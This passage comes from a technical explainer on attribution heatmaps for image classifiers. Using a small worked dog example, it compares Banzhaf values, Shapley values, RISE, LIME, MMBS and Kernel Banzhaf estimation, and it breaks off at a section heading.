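and its mean squared error is 9. The falls themselves have a variance of 33.75. Because the columns are orthogonal, each patch explains its own portion of that variance, equal to a quarter of its squared Banzhaf value: 20.25 for A and 2.25 each for B and C. The remaining 9 comes from patches acting in combination, and reducing it would take extra scores for pairs of patches.

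The result goes back to Hammer and Holzman (1992), who looked for the linear function closest to a given function of n yes-or-no variables in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*. They obtained the Banzhaf index, the version of the value used for voting bodies. Covert and colleagues prove the result for any real-valued score by checking that every derivative of the squared error is zero at the Banzhaf values. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, give the proof with columns of +1/2 and −1/2. They describe Hammer and Holzman's version as limited to functions that take only the values 0 and 1 and never fall when a player joins. However, Hammer and Holzman's abstract defines their functions as real-valued, which would include a classifier's score.

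Liu and colleagues leave the intercept out of their fit. This doesn't change the slopes, because each of their columns sums to zero. If the columns held 0s and 1s instead, they would not sum to zero, and leaving out the intercept would change the slopes.

### What happens without an intercept

Dropping the intercept corrects the prediction for the unaltered picture, but it leaves the patch scores to make up for the missing −3.

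The normal equations show how they do it. Suppose each patch is missing independently with probability q and present with probability p = 1 − q. Let Bᵢ be patch i's weighted Banzhaf value, its average effect when each other patch is present with probability p. Coin flips correspond to q = 1/2. Two different patches are both missing with probability q², so the equation for patch i is

qφᵢ + q² × (sum of the other patches' scores) = E[zᵢ g]

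With Φ for the sum of all the scores, this becomes

q(1 − q)φᵢ + q²Φ = E[zᵢ g]

The right-hand side is q times the average fall when patch i is missing. Bᵢ is the difference between the average fall with patch i missing and the average fall with it present, and E[g] mixes those two averages in proportions q and 1 − q. The average fall with patch i missing is therefore E[g] + (1 − q)Bᵢ. Substituting this and dividing by q gives

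φᵢ = Bᵢ + (E[g] − qΦ) / (1 − q)

The last term does not depend on i, so every patch receives the same constant, c. The scores then add up to Φ = ΣBᵢ + nc, and solving for c gives

c = (E[g] − q ΣBᵢ) / (1 − q + qn)

The numerator is the intercept of the earlier fit. In the dog example, the numerator is 4.5 − 7.5 = −3 and the denominator is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so c = −1.5. The map with the lowest infidelity is (7.5, 1.5, 1.5).

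The table compares its predictions with those of the other maps. The last row gives the mean squared error, which is the infidelity for the three maps without an intercept.

| Patches removed | Actual fall | Banzhaf values with intercept | Lowest-infidelity map | Banzhaf values alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
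| C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| A, B | 12 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| A, C | 12 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| B, C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 12 | 12 | 10.5 | 15 | 12 |
| Mean squared error | | 9 | 11.25 | 18 | 12 |

When each patch is removed with probability one half, the Shapley values have a lower infidelity than the Banzhaf values, even though these removals define the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf map has an error of 18. No linear fit can avoid 9 of this, and the other 9 is the square of the missing intercept.

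Infidelity can therefore penalise a map for an overall offset unrelated to how well it distinguishes the patches. Before scoring their maps, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each one by the constant that minimises its infidelity, and doing the same here removes most of this penalty. The infidelity of the Banzhaf values falls to 11.75 and that of the Shapley values to 11.33, while the best map stays at 11.25.

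### When the constant matters

Adding the same number to every patch's score doesn't change the ranking of the patches, so it doesn't affect insertion and deletion scores, but it can change the sign of a score near zero. Suppose the dog picture has a fourth patch, D, which shows only background and never affects the classifier's score. Its Banzhaf value is 0. The intercept is still −3, c becomes −3/2.5 = −1.2, and the lowest-infidelity map is (7.8, 1.8, 1.8, −1.2). In a heatmap with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, D would be blue.

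The sign of the constant depends on how the patches combine. It is negative in the dog example because the evidence is redundant, so the first removal often does nothing and later ones lower the score. It is positive for a picture with two patches that scores 12 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either patch or both lowers the score by 12, and the average fall is 9, counting the case where neither is removed. Both Banzhaf values are 6, the intercept is 9 − 6 = 3, and c = 3/1.5 = 2. The lowest-infidelity map is therefore (8, 8), and an irrelevant third patch would get a positive score.

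With coin flips, c is the intercept times 2/(n + 1), so it approaches zero as n grows if the intercept stays the same. Surrounding the dog with 46 background patches, making 49 in all, changes c from −1.5 to −0.12. The map becomes 8.88 for the head, 2.88 for each half of the body and −0.12 for each background patch. Its infidelity is 9.18, slightly above the 9 for a fit with an intercept.

If a finer grid splits the same evidence among more patches, the intercept can grow, but the constant c still tends to zero. Suppose the score can vary by at most R. The patches together cannot explain more than the total variance, which is at most R²/4, so the squared Banzhaf values sum to at most R². The Banzhaf values themselves then sum to at most R√n in absolute value, and the absolute value of c is at most R(2 + √n)/(n + 1). For 49 patches, this bound is 0.18R.

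A small constant can still matter because the typical score also gets smaller. In the 49-patch dog picture, the average Banzhaf value is 15/49, or about 0.31, so a shift of 0.12 is nearly 40 per cent of the average. The head's score hardly changes, but a patch with a true value of 0.1 would appear to count against "dog".

The simplest remedy is to fit an intercept and leave it off the heatmap. Some descriptions of the method don't make clear that an intercept is needed. Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, give an equal-weight fit without one and credit Hammer and Holzman with proving that it yields the Banzhaf value. Their formula predicts the score from the patches that are present, rather than the fall in score from those that are missing. For the picture that needs both of its patches, it gives (4, 4), while the Banzhaf values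 are (6, 6). Liu and colleagues mention another older formulation that recovers the Banzhaf values only up to an unknown constant.

### Keeping more or fewer of the patches

If each of 49 patches is removed with probability one half, about 95 per cent of the resulting pictures contain between 18 and 31 patches. Covert and colleagues note that sampling all sets equally puts nearly all the weight on sets of about half the features. The Banzhaf value therefore describes how a classifier behaves on half-covered pictures, which are unlike those in normal training data.

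Changing p shifts the weight towards pictures with more or fewer patches removed. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that the slopes of the best fit with an intercept are then the weighted Banzhaf values. The proof is much the same as before. Subtracting q instead of 1/2 from each zᵢ makes the columns orthogonal again when each row is weighted by its probability. Each player can have its own probability, as long as the players are independent.

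In the dog example, the head (A) adds 12 points unless both halves of the body (B and C) are present, which happens with probability p². Patch B adds 12 points only when C is present and A is missing, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The weighted Banzhaf values are therefore 12(1 − p²) for A and 12p(1 − p) for B and for C.

| Probability of presence, p | A (head) | B (half of body) | C (half of body) | Sum |
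|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 11.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 15.75 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 9.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.28 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 4.44 |
| close to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p is close to 1, the other patches are almost always present, so each value approaches that patch's occlusion score. When p is close to 0, the other patches are almost always missing, so each value approaches the effect of showing that patch alone. Covert and colleagues get the same two results from fits with an intercept to only a few pictures. Fitting to the full picture and those with one patch missing gives the occlusion scores, and fitting to the blank picture and those with only one patch showing gives the effects of the patches alone.

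Without an intercept, the constant c disappears as p approaches 1, so the lowest-infidelity map approaches the occlusion scores. As p approaches 0, c approaches the amount that, when added to each patch's score, makes the scores sum to the fall in the classifier's output from the full picture to the blank one. In the picture that needs both patches, the map then approaches (6, 6), even though neither patch has any effect on its own.

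The choice of p can also determine whether a patch appears to raise or lower the class score. The red marker in the earlier cat picture raises the cat score by 4 when the cat is missing and lowers it by 2 when the cat is present. Its weighted Banzhaf value is 4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p, which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. Nagarajan and colleagues use p = 0.5 in their experiments, which would make the value positive.

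The main practical reason to choose p above one half is to keep the altered pictures closer to normal ones. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) make this argument for models that rate how well a picture matches a caption, pointing out that pictures become unrecognisable, and captions ambiguous, when too much is missing. Their method keeps each image patch and each piece of text with probability p, then minimises the squared prediction error with a constant term included.

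However, a higher p brings back occlusion's problem with redundant evidence. At p = 0.9, a 49-patch picture loses about five patches on average, and the head's value in the dog example is only 2.28. No setting of p gives both nearly normal pictures and a thorough test of what happens when several pieces of evidence disappear together.

Averaging the weighted Banzhaf values evenly over all p from 0 to 1 avoids choosing a single p and gives the Shapley values. For the dog's head, the average of 12(1 − p²) is 12 × (1 − 1/3) = 8. For each half of the body, the average of 12p(1 − p) is 12 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 2.

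### RISE and the average score of random masks

Some widely used heatmaps contain Banzhaf values that are not labelled as such. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) scores each pixel by running the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averaging the class probability over the copies that keep that pixel. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients or weights.

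Consider a simplified version with separate patches, each kept independently with probability one half. The overall average score, E[v], lies halfway between the average with patch i present and the average with it missing. The difference between those two averages is the Banzhaf value, so

RISE score of i = E[v | i present] = E[v] + Bᵢ/2

In the dog example, the average score over all eight pictures is 7.5. Every picture with the head scores 12, which equals 7.5 + 9/2. The four pictures with B score 0, 12, 12 and 12, so their average is 9, which equals 7.5 + 3/2. The RISE map is therefore (12, 9, 9). For other values of p, the formula becomes E[v] + (1 − p)Bᵢ.

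*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares the weights used by the Banzhaf value and RISE. Both give a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ to the score of every picture that contains the patch. The Banzhaf value also subtracts the scores of the pictures without the patch, using the same weight, while RISE gives them no weight.

The ranking is the same, but a score of zero no longer marks a patch with no effect. An irrelevant background patch would get 7.5 in the dog example, and a patch that lowers the dog score could still get a positive number. Since RISE averages probabilities, none of its scores can be negative. Only differences within a map are informative. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which the network also detects a cow, and the map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. The contrast between that sheep and the rest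 of the picture supports the interpretation that the network takes it for a cow, whatever the overall level of the map.

The actual method uses smooth masks instead of separate patches. It draws a 7 by 7 grid of 0s and 1s, enlarges it with gradual transitions between cells, shifts it by a random number of pixels, and crops it to the size of the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues didn't mask pixels independently because slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in a network's output, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. Gradual transitions also avoid adding sharp edges to the picture.

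As a result, many pixels are dimmed instead of fully removed, and neighbouring pixels darken together. If M is the mask's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, the pixel's score is

E[v × M] / E[M] = E[v] + Cov(v, M) / E[M]

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the score and the mask value rise and fall together. With independent patches at p = 1/2 the covariance is Bᵢ/4, which brings back the earlier formula. With smooth masks, a pixel that the classifier ignores can still get a high score if an important pixel lies next to it, because both tend to be bright in the same copies. The map is therefore closer to a blurred picture of Banzhaf effects than to a list of exact values. A least-squares fit would try to separate the neighbours, at the risk of the unstable scores seen with Square.

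Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with ordinary occlusion, which used a 64 by 64 pixel window moved in steps of 8 pixels. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.142 for occlusion (lower is better), and an insertion score of 0.727, against 0.662 (higher is better). RISE also did better on VGG16. This is some evidence that removing random combinations of regions ranks them better than removing one region at a time, but the comparison is uneven. RISE used 8,000 masks for each ResNet-50 map, while a window that stays inside the picture has only 441 positions, and the large square window also differs in shape from RISE's masks.

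### Why the values need not add up

The Banzhaf values of the dog picture add up to 15, although the score rises by only 12 from the blank picture to the full one. To see why, imagine making patches gradually more likely to appear. When each is present with probability p, the average dog score is

h(p) = 12(p + p² − p³)

This curve starts at 0, passes through 7.5 at p = 1/2 and ends at 12. Its slope at any p is the sum of the weighted Banzhaf values there, because raising p slightly makes every patch slightly more likely to appear, and each patch adds its average effect. At p = 1/2 the slope is 15. Completeness requires the values to sum to the total rise of 12, which is also the average slope because p runs from 0 to 1. The slope at p = 1/2 equals this average if the curve is a straight line, but otherwise it can be higher or lower. The Shapley value averages each patch's effect over all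 p, so the Shapley values sum to the total rise.

There are good reasons not to mind the Banzhaf value's lack of completeness. Completeness ties the scores to the output on a blank picture, and Picard and colleagues found that networks often make confident predictions on such pictures. When each of 49 patches is removed with probability one half, the blank picture is one of about 563 trillion equally likely versions, so a strange output there has almost no influence on the Banzhaf values. Covert and colleagues say that the choice between completeness and the Banzhaf value's guarantee about merged patches may depend on the use.

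The weights listed by Lin and colleagues show another advantage of the Banzhaf value, which is that an error in a single output barely changes it. Suppose the classifier's output on the full picture is wrong by 1 point. With 49 patches, this changes every occlusion score by 1, every Shapley value by 1/49, and every Banzhaf value by 1/2⁴⁸. Spreading the weight evenly doesn't protect against systematic errors, though, such as those of a network that reacts to black squares in general. If every output can be wrong by up to 1 point in the least favourable direction, a patch's score can be off by 2 under all three methods.

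The argument for completeness is that it lets a map divide the score among the patches. With the Shapley values, one can say that the head accounts for 8 of the 12 points. The Banzhaf values give the head 9 and the other two patches 6 between them, which adds up to 15, so it makes no sense to say that the head accounts for 9 of the 12. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value partly for this reason.

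Completeness also prevents the attributions from all being close to zero. Suppose a 49-patch picture contains ten patches, any one of which is enough for the full score of 12. Each of these patches changes the score only if the other nine are missing, which has probability 1/512. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 12/512, or about 0.02, while its Shapley value is 1.2. The Banzhaf map is nearly blank, yet it predicts the effect of coin-flip removals well, because at least one of the ten patches almost always remains. Even a map of zeros would have an infidelity of only 0.14.

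One can enforce completeness by choosing the best-fitting map among those with the right total. For coin-flip removals, this again adds the same constant to every Banzhaf value, here the right total minus the sum of the Banzhaf values, divided by n. In the dog example the constant is (12 − 15)/3 = −1, and the result is (8, 2, 2). The result always equals the Shapley values when there are three patches, but usually not when there are more. In the picture with ten sufficient patches, the adjustment gives each of them 0.26 and each of the 39 irrelevant patches 0.24. The scores add up to 12, but a patch that the classifier ignores gets almost as much credit as one that is sufficient on its own.

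## Weighting removals by how many patches are missing: the Shapley value and LIME

Requiring the scores to add up to 12 turned the dog picture's Banzhaf values into its Shapley values, but this is only guaranteed for pictures with up to three patches. With more patches, the fit also has to change how often it tries removals of each size. The right frequencies come from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced KernelSHAP, and Yeh and colleagues restate them as a perturbation distribution. Each removal of k patches out of n has a probability proportional to

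w(k) = (n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k))

In the dog picture, w is 1/3 for every removal of one or two patches, so these six removals are equally likely. The formula divides by zero when no patches or all patches are removed, so the weight is infinite in those two cases.

### Completeness as a constraint

The formula does not define a probability distribution as written, because two of its weights are infinite. Lundberg and Lee treat these two weights as conditions that the map must meet exactly. The predicted fall must be zero when no patches are missing, which is always true in a fit without an intercept. It must equal the actual fall when all patches are missing, which is the completeness condition. The Shapley values are therefore the map with the lowest infidelity among those that satisfy completeness.

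Leaving out the constraint gives a different map. Each patch is missing in half of the six removals, and each pair is missing in one of them, so the equation for patch i is

φᵢ/2 + (sum of the other two scores)/6 = E[zᵢ g]

The right-hand side is 4 for the head and 2 for each half of the body. The solution is (7.2, 1.2, 1.2), which adds up to only 9.6 and has an infidelity of 14.4. Requiring the scores to add up to 12 raises each by 0.8 and gives the Shapley values, (8, 2, 2), with an infidelity of 16.

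The constraint adds the same amount to every patch, so the differences between patches must come from the six ordinary removals. For any n, solving the equations for two patches i and j gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = average of g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T ∪ {j})

Here T is a random group of the other patches, with every size from 0 to n − 2 equally likely, and g is the fall when that group is missing. Subtracting one patch's Shapley formula from another's gives the same average, so the list of Shapley values is the only map with these differences and the right total.

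When we compare A with B in the dog picture, T is either empty or contains C. Removing A or B alone leaves the score unchanged, so the first difference is 0. Removing A and C lowers the score by 12, while removing B and C leaves it unchanged, so the second difference is 12. The average of the two is 6, so A's value is 6 more than B's. B and C have equal values by symmetry, and the three values sum to 12, so they must be (8, 2, 2).

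Software can enforce the constraint by replacing φ_C with 12 − φ_A − φ_B and fitting the other two scores. Alternatively, it can put a very large weight on the two extreme removals. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) uses a weight of a million, with the other weights scaled to add up to 1. In the dog picture, the scores then add up to within a millionth of 12. Even a weight of 1 gives (7.83, 1.83, 1.83), which adds up to about 11.5.

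### How damaged the test pictures look

There are C(n, k) ways to remove k patches, so the total weight on removals of size k is proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k). That weight is highest when almost no patches or almost all of them are missing. A 224 by 224 pixel picture cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 patches, and the weights divide as follows.

| Patches missing, out of 196 | Shapley weights | Each patch removed with probability one half |
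|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 25.5% | practically 0 |
| 11 to 84 | 22.2% | 2.7% |
| 85 to 111 | 4.7% | 94.6% |
| 112 to 185 | 22.2% | 2.7% |
| 186 to 195 | 25.5% | practically 0 |

Sampling pictures in proportion to the Shapley weights leaves about a quarter of them almost intact and another quarter almost entirely replaced. If a coin flip decides whether to remove each patch, nearly every picture is missing about half of its patches. Neither rule limits the classifier to normal pictures, but the Shapley weights at least include many that are close to normal.

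These percentages exaggerate the influence of the extremes on the final scores. A picture with one patch missing gives 195 comparisons between a removed patch and a kept one, while a picture with 98 missing gives 98 × 98 = 9,604. The weights exactly cancel this difference, so every number of missing patches from 1 to 195 counts equally in the differences between Shapley values, and the two extreme rows together account for about a tenth.

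### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also predicts the classifier's output from the patches that remain, but it weights the pictures by a rule of thumb. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard software, which starts by cutting the picture into superpixels, irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An example in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) has 84 superpixels.

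The software then makes 1,000 altered copies, removing each superpixel with probability one half and filling the gap with that superpixel's average colour. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model with an intercept, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Users usually see the five superpixels with the highest positive scores.

For a copy with k of n superpixels missing, the weight is

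exp(−(1 − √(1 − k/n))² / σ²)

where σ² sets the width of the weighting. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the default is equivalent to σ² = 0.125. An intact picture then has a weight of 1, a half-covered one 0.50, and a blank one 0.0003.

Weighting a copy more heavily has the same effect on the fit as drawing it more often, so the closeness weight in effect changes the perturbation distribution. LIME's other differences from infidelity minimisation are an intercept and a small ridge penalty. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that the penalty is negligible with 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels.

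The method in the original LIME paper differs somewhat from the software. Ribeiro and colleagues draw the number of superpixels to keep from a uniform distribution, instead of flipping a coin for each superpixel, and select a limited number of superpixels before the final fit. The comparisons below apply to the software's coin flips.

Any superpixel of uniform colour gets a score near zero here because, like the dog's black nose, it already matches its replacement. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShapBPT* that LIME also cannot refine its superpixels when they fit the object badly. Their method merges pixels into a tree of regions, then repeatedly splits the region with the largest score. At each split it averages a region's contribution with and without its sibling, an approximation to the Shapley value known as the Owen value.

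The scores still add up to the full fall, but they depend on the tree. If the dog picture first splits into head and body, the map is (6, 3, 3). If it first splits into AB and C, the map is (9, 3, 0), so C gets nothing although it has the same effect as B. In a study, 20 people preferred the maps from *ShapBPT*, but preference doesn't show that a map is accurate.

### Between the Banzhaf value and occlusion

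Lin and colleagues compared LIME with other methods by writing each as a linear operator, a table of coefficients that turns the classifier's 2ⁿ outputs into n scores. They varied σ² for pictures with 10, 15, 20 and 25 features. As σ² grows, every weight approaches 1 and LIME approaches the Banzhaf value. As σ² shrinks towards zero, LIME approaches occlusion in their numerical results, but they do not prove this limit. At σ² = 0.25, which they take as the default for images, the distance between LIME's table and the Banzhaf table is close to zero.

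This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lin and colleagues measured the absolute distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The coefficients in the Banzhaf table are so small that the table is only 2√(n/2ⁿ) from a table of zeros, or 0.0017 for 25 patches. A method that gave every patch a score of zero would therefore also look close. Their default σ² is also twice the value that follows from Garreau and Mardaoui's formula.

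With σ² = 0.125 and no ridge penalty, LIME's map for the three-patch dog picture is about (5.5, 2.7, 2.7), far from the Banzhaf values of (9, 3, 3). Adding 46 background patches changes the map to about (8.8, 3.0, 3.0), with almost zero for the background. The closeness weight matters much less in the larger picture because nearly all the copies are about half covered and so get similar weights. With 84 superpixels, the weight lowers the average number missing only from 42 to about 41. Despite the "local" in its name, LIME with its default settings mostly describes the classifier's behaviour on half-covered pictures.

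Garreau and Mardaoui show another consequence with a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers p superpixels and the weighting is wide, LIME gives each of them a score of about 1/2^(p−1). Runs with the default settings on a handwritten digit closely matched this value. The Shapley value of each superpixel is 1/p, which Sarpong and Commey derive for any model output that requires all the parts in a set to be present.

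For a shape covering two superpixels, LIME and the Shapley value both give each superpixel 1/2. For a shape covering ten, the Shapley value gives each 0.1, while LIME gives each about 0.002, or only 0.02 in total. Garreau and Mardaoui correctly describe LIME as dividing the importance evenly, but the amount it divides shrinks as the shape covers more superpixels. Sampling makes this worse, because only about one in 1,024 random copies contains the whole ten-superpixel shape, and the software makes 1,000 copies.

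### Which value to prefer

The usual argument for the Shapley value rests on axioms, properties that a good attribution method should have. Sarpong and Commey list four: completeness, equal scores for patches with equal effects, a score of zero for a patch with no effect, and linearity, meaning that the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Only the Shapley value has all four. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) notes that the Banzhaf value lacks only completeness, so these axioms favour the Shapley value only if one wants completeness.

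Lundberg and Lee state the uniqueness result differently. They require that a constant plus the scores equal the classifier's output on the full picture, that missing parts get zero, and that a change to the model lower a patch's score only if it lowers the patch's contribution in some context. These three conditions do not guarantee uniqueness, because a map of zeros with a constant of 12 also meets them for the dog picture. Ruling out that map requires the constant to equal the score of the blank picture, which brings back completeness. The Banzhaf value already satisfies the third condition.

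*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) defends completeness as the critical property because it connects the scores to the quantity being explained. It also points out that the usual axioms govern only how a method combines the classifier's outputs, not how it removes parts of the input. A poor replacement for the removed parts can therefore produce misleading scores that satisfy every axiom.

The Banzhaf value also has a uniqueness result. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), it is the only weighted average of marginal contributions that always gives a merged patch the sum of its two parts' values. It also weights every set of patches equally, but most sets contain about half of the patches, so sets of about that size get most of the total weight. The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, so individual sets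 of different sizes can have very different weights. The choice between the two depends on which pictures with missing patches one cares about.

The other argument for the Banzhaf value is that it is robust to noise, whether the error is in one output or spread over many. Lin and colleagues calculate how far such errors can move the map, measuring both the errors and the movement by the square root of the sum of squares. For 49 patches, an error of size 1 can move the Banzhaf map by at most 0.00000008, the Shapley map by 0.20 and the occlusion map by 7.1. The Banzhaf value has the lowest maximum of any method that treats patches symmetrically and keeps each score between the patch's smallest and largest contributions. The Shapley value has the lowest if the symmetry requirement is replaced with completeness.

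These figures are for a map computed by running the classifier on all 563 trillion versions of the picture. A map computed from a few thousand runs depends much more on each output, so it loses most of this protection.

The choice may matter less for ranking patches than for their scores. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that the two values often rank features similarly in practice, as they do in the dog picture. Neither ranking is guaranteed to be the best. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that the Shapley value is unreliable for maximising a score much like the insertion score, and traces the problem to linearity, which the Banzhaf value shares. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) chooses how much weight to give each set size, and in tests on tabular data it reproduced the model's predictions with less error than the Shapley value.

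The Shapley value is still better for dividing a score among patches, but Banzhaf values with an intercept are better for predicting the score when many patches are removed at random.

### From Shapley values to integrated gradients

Even estimating Shapley values for single pixels takes a lot of computation. Adding the pixels one at a time in a random order takes one run of the classifier per pixel, and a good estimate needs many orders. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) reduces the computation by adding many pixels at once.

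Their method starts from the replacement image and puts the pixels in random order. It moves the first m pixels together in a straight line from their replacement values to their real ones, and uses integrated gradients to divide the change in output among them. It repeats this for each later group and averages the results over many orders. With m = 1, this is Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value for a fixed replacement image, and with all the pixels in one group it is ordinary integrated gradients.

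Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients can disagree because integrated gradients also depends on pictures with partly brightened pixels. Suppose the output is a × b², where a and b are two pixels that go from 0 to 1. Neither pixel raises the output without the other, so Baseline Shapley gives each 1/2. Integrated gradients brightens both together. At brightness t, the output rises at a rate of t² for a and 2t² for b, and averaging these rates over t from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 and 2/3. Both methods satisfy completeness, since each pair of attributions adds up to 1, the total change in the output.

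Schut and colleagues separately score each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. On ResNet-50, one random order took 696 seconds with the one-at-a-time method and 0.23 seconds with MMBS in eight steps, about 3,000 times faster. At these speeds, the 1,024 orders they used for each map would take about eight days with the one-at-a-time method and four minutes with MMBS.

They checked the accuracy of this shortcut on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where they could run the slow method for 10,000 orders. With at least eight steps and as many orders as steps, MMBS came very close to the slow method's maps. With one step, the squared error was more than 1.1 times the sum of squares of the slow method's map, so a map of zeros would have been closer. On ImageNet the slow method needed too much compute to run for long enough, so the evidence there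 is indirect. MMBS also satisfies completeness only on average, because it samples the gradient at random points instead of integrating it exactly.

Schut and colleagues then compared deletion scores, where lower is better, on about 1,000 pictures per network. The vision transformer in the table processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

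| Method | Fashion-MNIST network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

MMBS had the lowest average on all three networks, although it only narrowly beat guided integrated gradients on the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, even removing pixels in a random order gives a score of 0.160, so the class probability falls quickly whichever pixels are removed. Some of the drop probably comes from damage to the picture rather than loss of evidence.

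MMBS's advantage also depends on using the same replacement for the map and the test. On ResNet-50, with black as the replacement in both, MMBS had a deletion score of 0.011 and integrated gradients 0.031. When Schut and colleagues kept the same maps but turned deleted pixels white, MMBS scored 0.183 and integrated gradients 0.080. A low deletion score for MMBS is therefore good evidence about the effect of one replacement, but much weaker evidence about which pixels the classifier uses in general. Completeness does not remove this dependence. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers MMBS, because the exact version of MMBS satisfies completeness and linearity.

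## Estimating Banzhaf values from a limited number of model runs

Computing the exact Banzhaf values of the three-patch dog picture takes eight runs of the classifier, one for each version of the picture. A photograph divided into a 14 by 14 grid has 196 patches and so 2¹⁹⁶ versions, about 10⁵⁹. In practice, a few thousand runs are feasible. Liu and colleagues used 20 runs per feature in their main benchmark, or 3,920 runs for 196 patches. At about 216 runs a second, the rate implied by Schut and colleagues' ResNet-50 timings, this would take around 18 seconds per picture.

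### Three ways to use the runs

The simplest estimator, Monte Carlo sampling, treats each patch separately. To estimate the value of patch i, one flips a coin for every other patch to choose a set S, runs the classifier with and without patch i, and records the difference. The estimate is the average over many such sets:

Monte Carlo estimate of i = average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This estimate is correct on average, but each run is used for only one patch. With 3,920 runs, each of the 196 patches gets 20, which give ten differences. For the dog's head, a difference is 12 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, so an average of ten differences is typically off from the true value of 9 by about 1.6.

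Maximum Sample Reuse, which Wang and Jia introduced in 2023 to measure the value of training data, uses every run for every patch. It flips a coin for all the patches at once, runs the classifier on the result, and later sorts the runs into two groups for each patch:

Maximum Sample Reuse estimate of i = average score with i present − average score with i missing

RISE uses only the first of these averages. For each patch, each average now covers about 1,960 runs. But the two groups of runs also differ in their other patches, so a background patch gets a positive score if the head happens to be visible more often in the runs that include it. Monte Carlo sampling always gives an irrelevant patch a score of exactly zero, because the two runs it compares differ only in that patch.

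Kernel Banzhaf, the method of Liu and colleagues, also uses every run for every patch, but it fits all the scores together, so it can account for the effects of the other patches. It picks a random set of patches, including each with probability 1/2, and runs the classifier once with only those patches visible and once with only the remaining patches visible. Each picture becomes a row of a matrix, with +1/2 for a visible patch and −1/2 for a missing one, and the classifier's score is the target for that row. After sampling enough pairs, the method fits the scores by least squares. The solution is an estimate of the Banzhaf values, and would equal them exactly if the matrix contained all 2ⁿ possible rows.

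### One pair from the dog picture

Suppose the coin flips keep A and B. The complement keeps only C, and the pair gives two rows:

| Patches kept | A (head) | B (half of body) | C (half of body) | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 12 |
| C | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |

The two rows are exact opposites, so only the difference between their scores affects the fit. The pair therefore amounts to one equation:

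φ_A + φ_B − φ_C = 12 − 0 = 12

The picture has three other pairs. Keeping A and C, then B, gives φ_A − φ_B + φ_C = 12. Keeping A, then B and C, gives φ_A − φ_B − φ_C = 0. The full and blank pictures give φ_A + φ_B + φ_C = 12. Any three of the four equations have a single solution, which depends on the three sampled. Without the full and blank pictures it is (12, 6, 6), and without the pair that separates A from B and C it is (12, 0, 0). Fitting all four equations gives the Banzhaf values, (9, 3, 3).

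Each pair of runs gives only one equation, so estimating values for n patches takes at least n different pairs, or 2n runs. The published pseudocode requires only more than n runs, which can be too few, but 20n runs is well above the minimum.

Pairing also makes an intercept unnecessary. In a random sample of single pictures, the columns usually don't add up to zero, so without an intercept the average dog score of 7.5 would distort the patch scores. With pairs, every column adds up to zero, as it does in the full list of 2ⁿ pictures. The joint effects of two patches also cancel, because two patches that are both visible in one picture are both missing from the other. Liu and colleagues found that pairing reduced the error in their experiments, although their theoretical guarantee is almost the same without it.

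### The budget for a 14 by 14 grid

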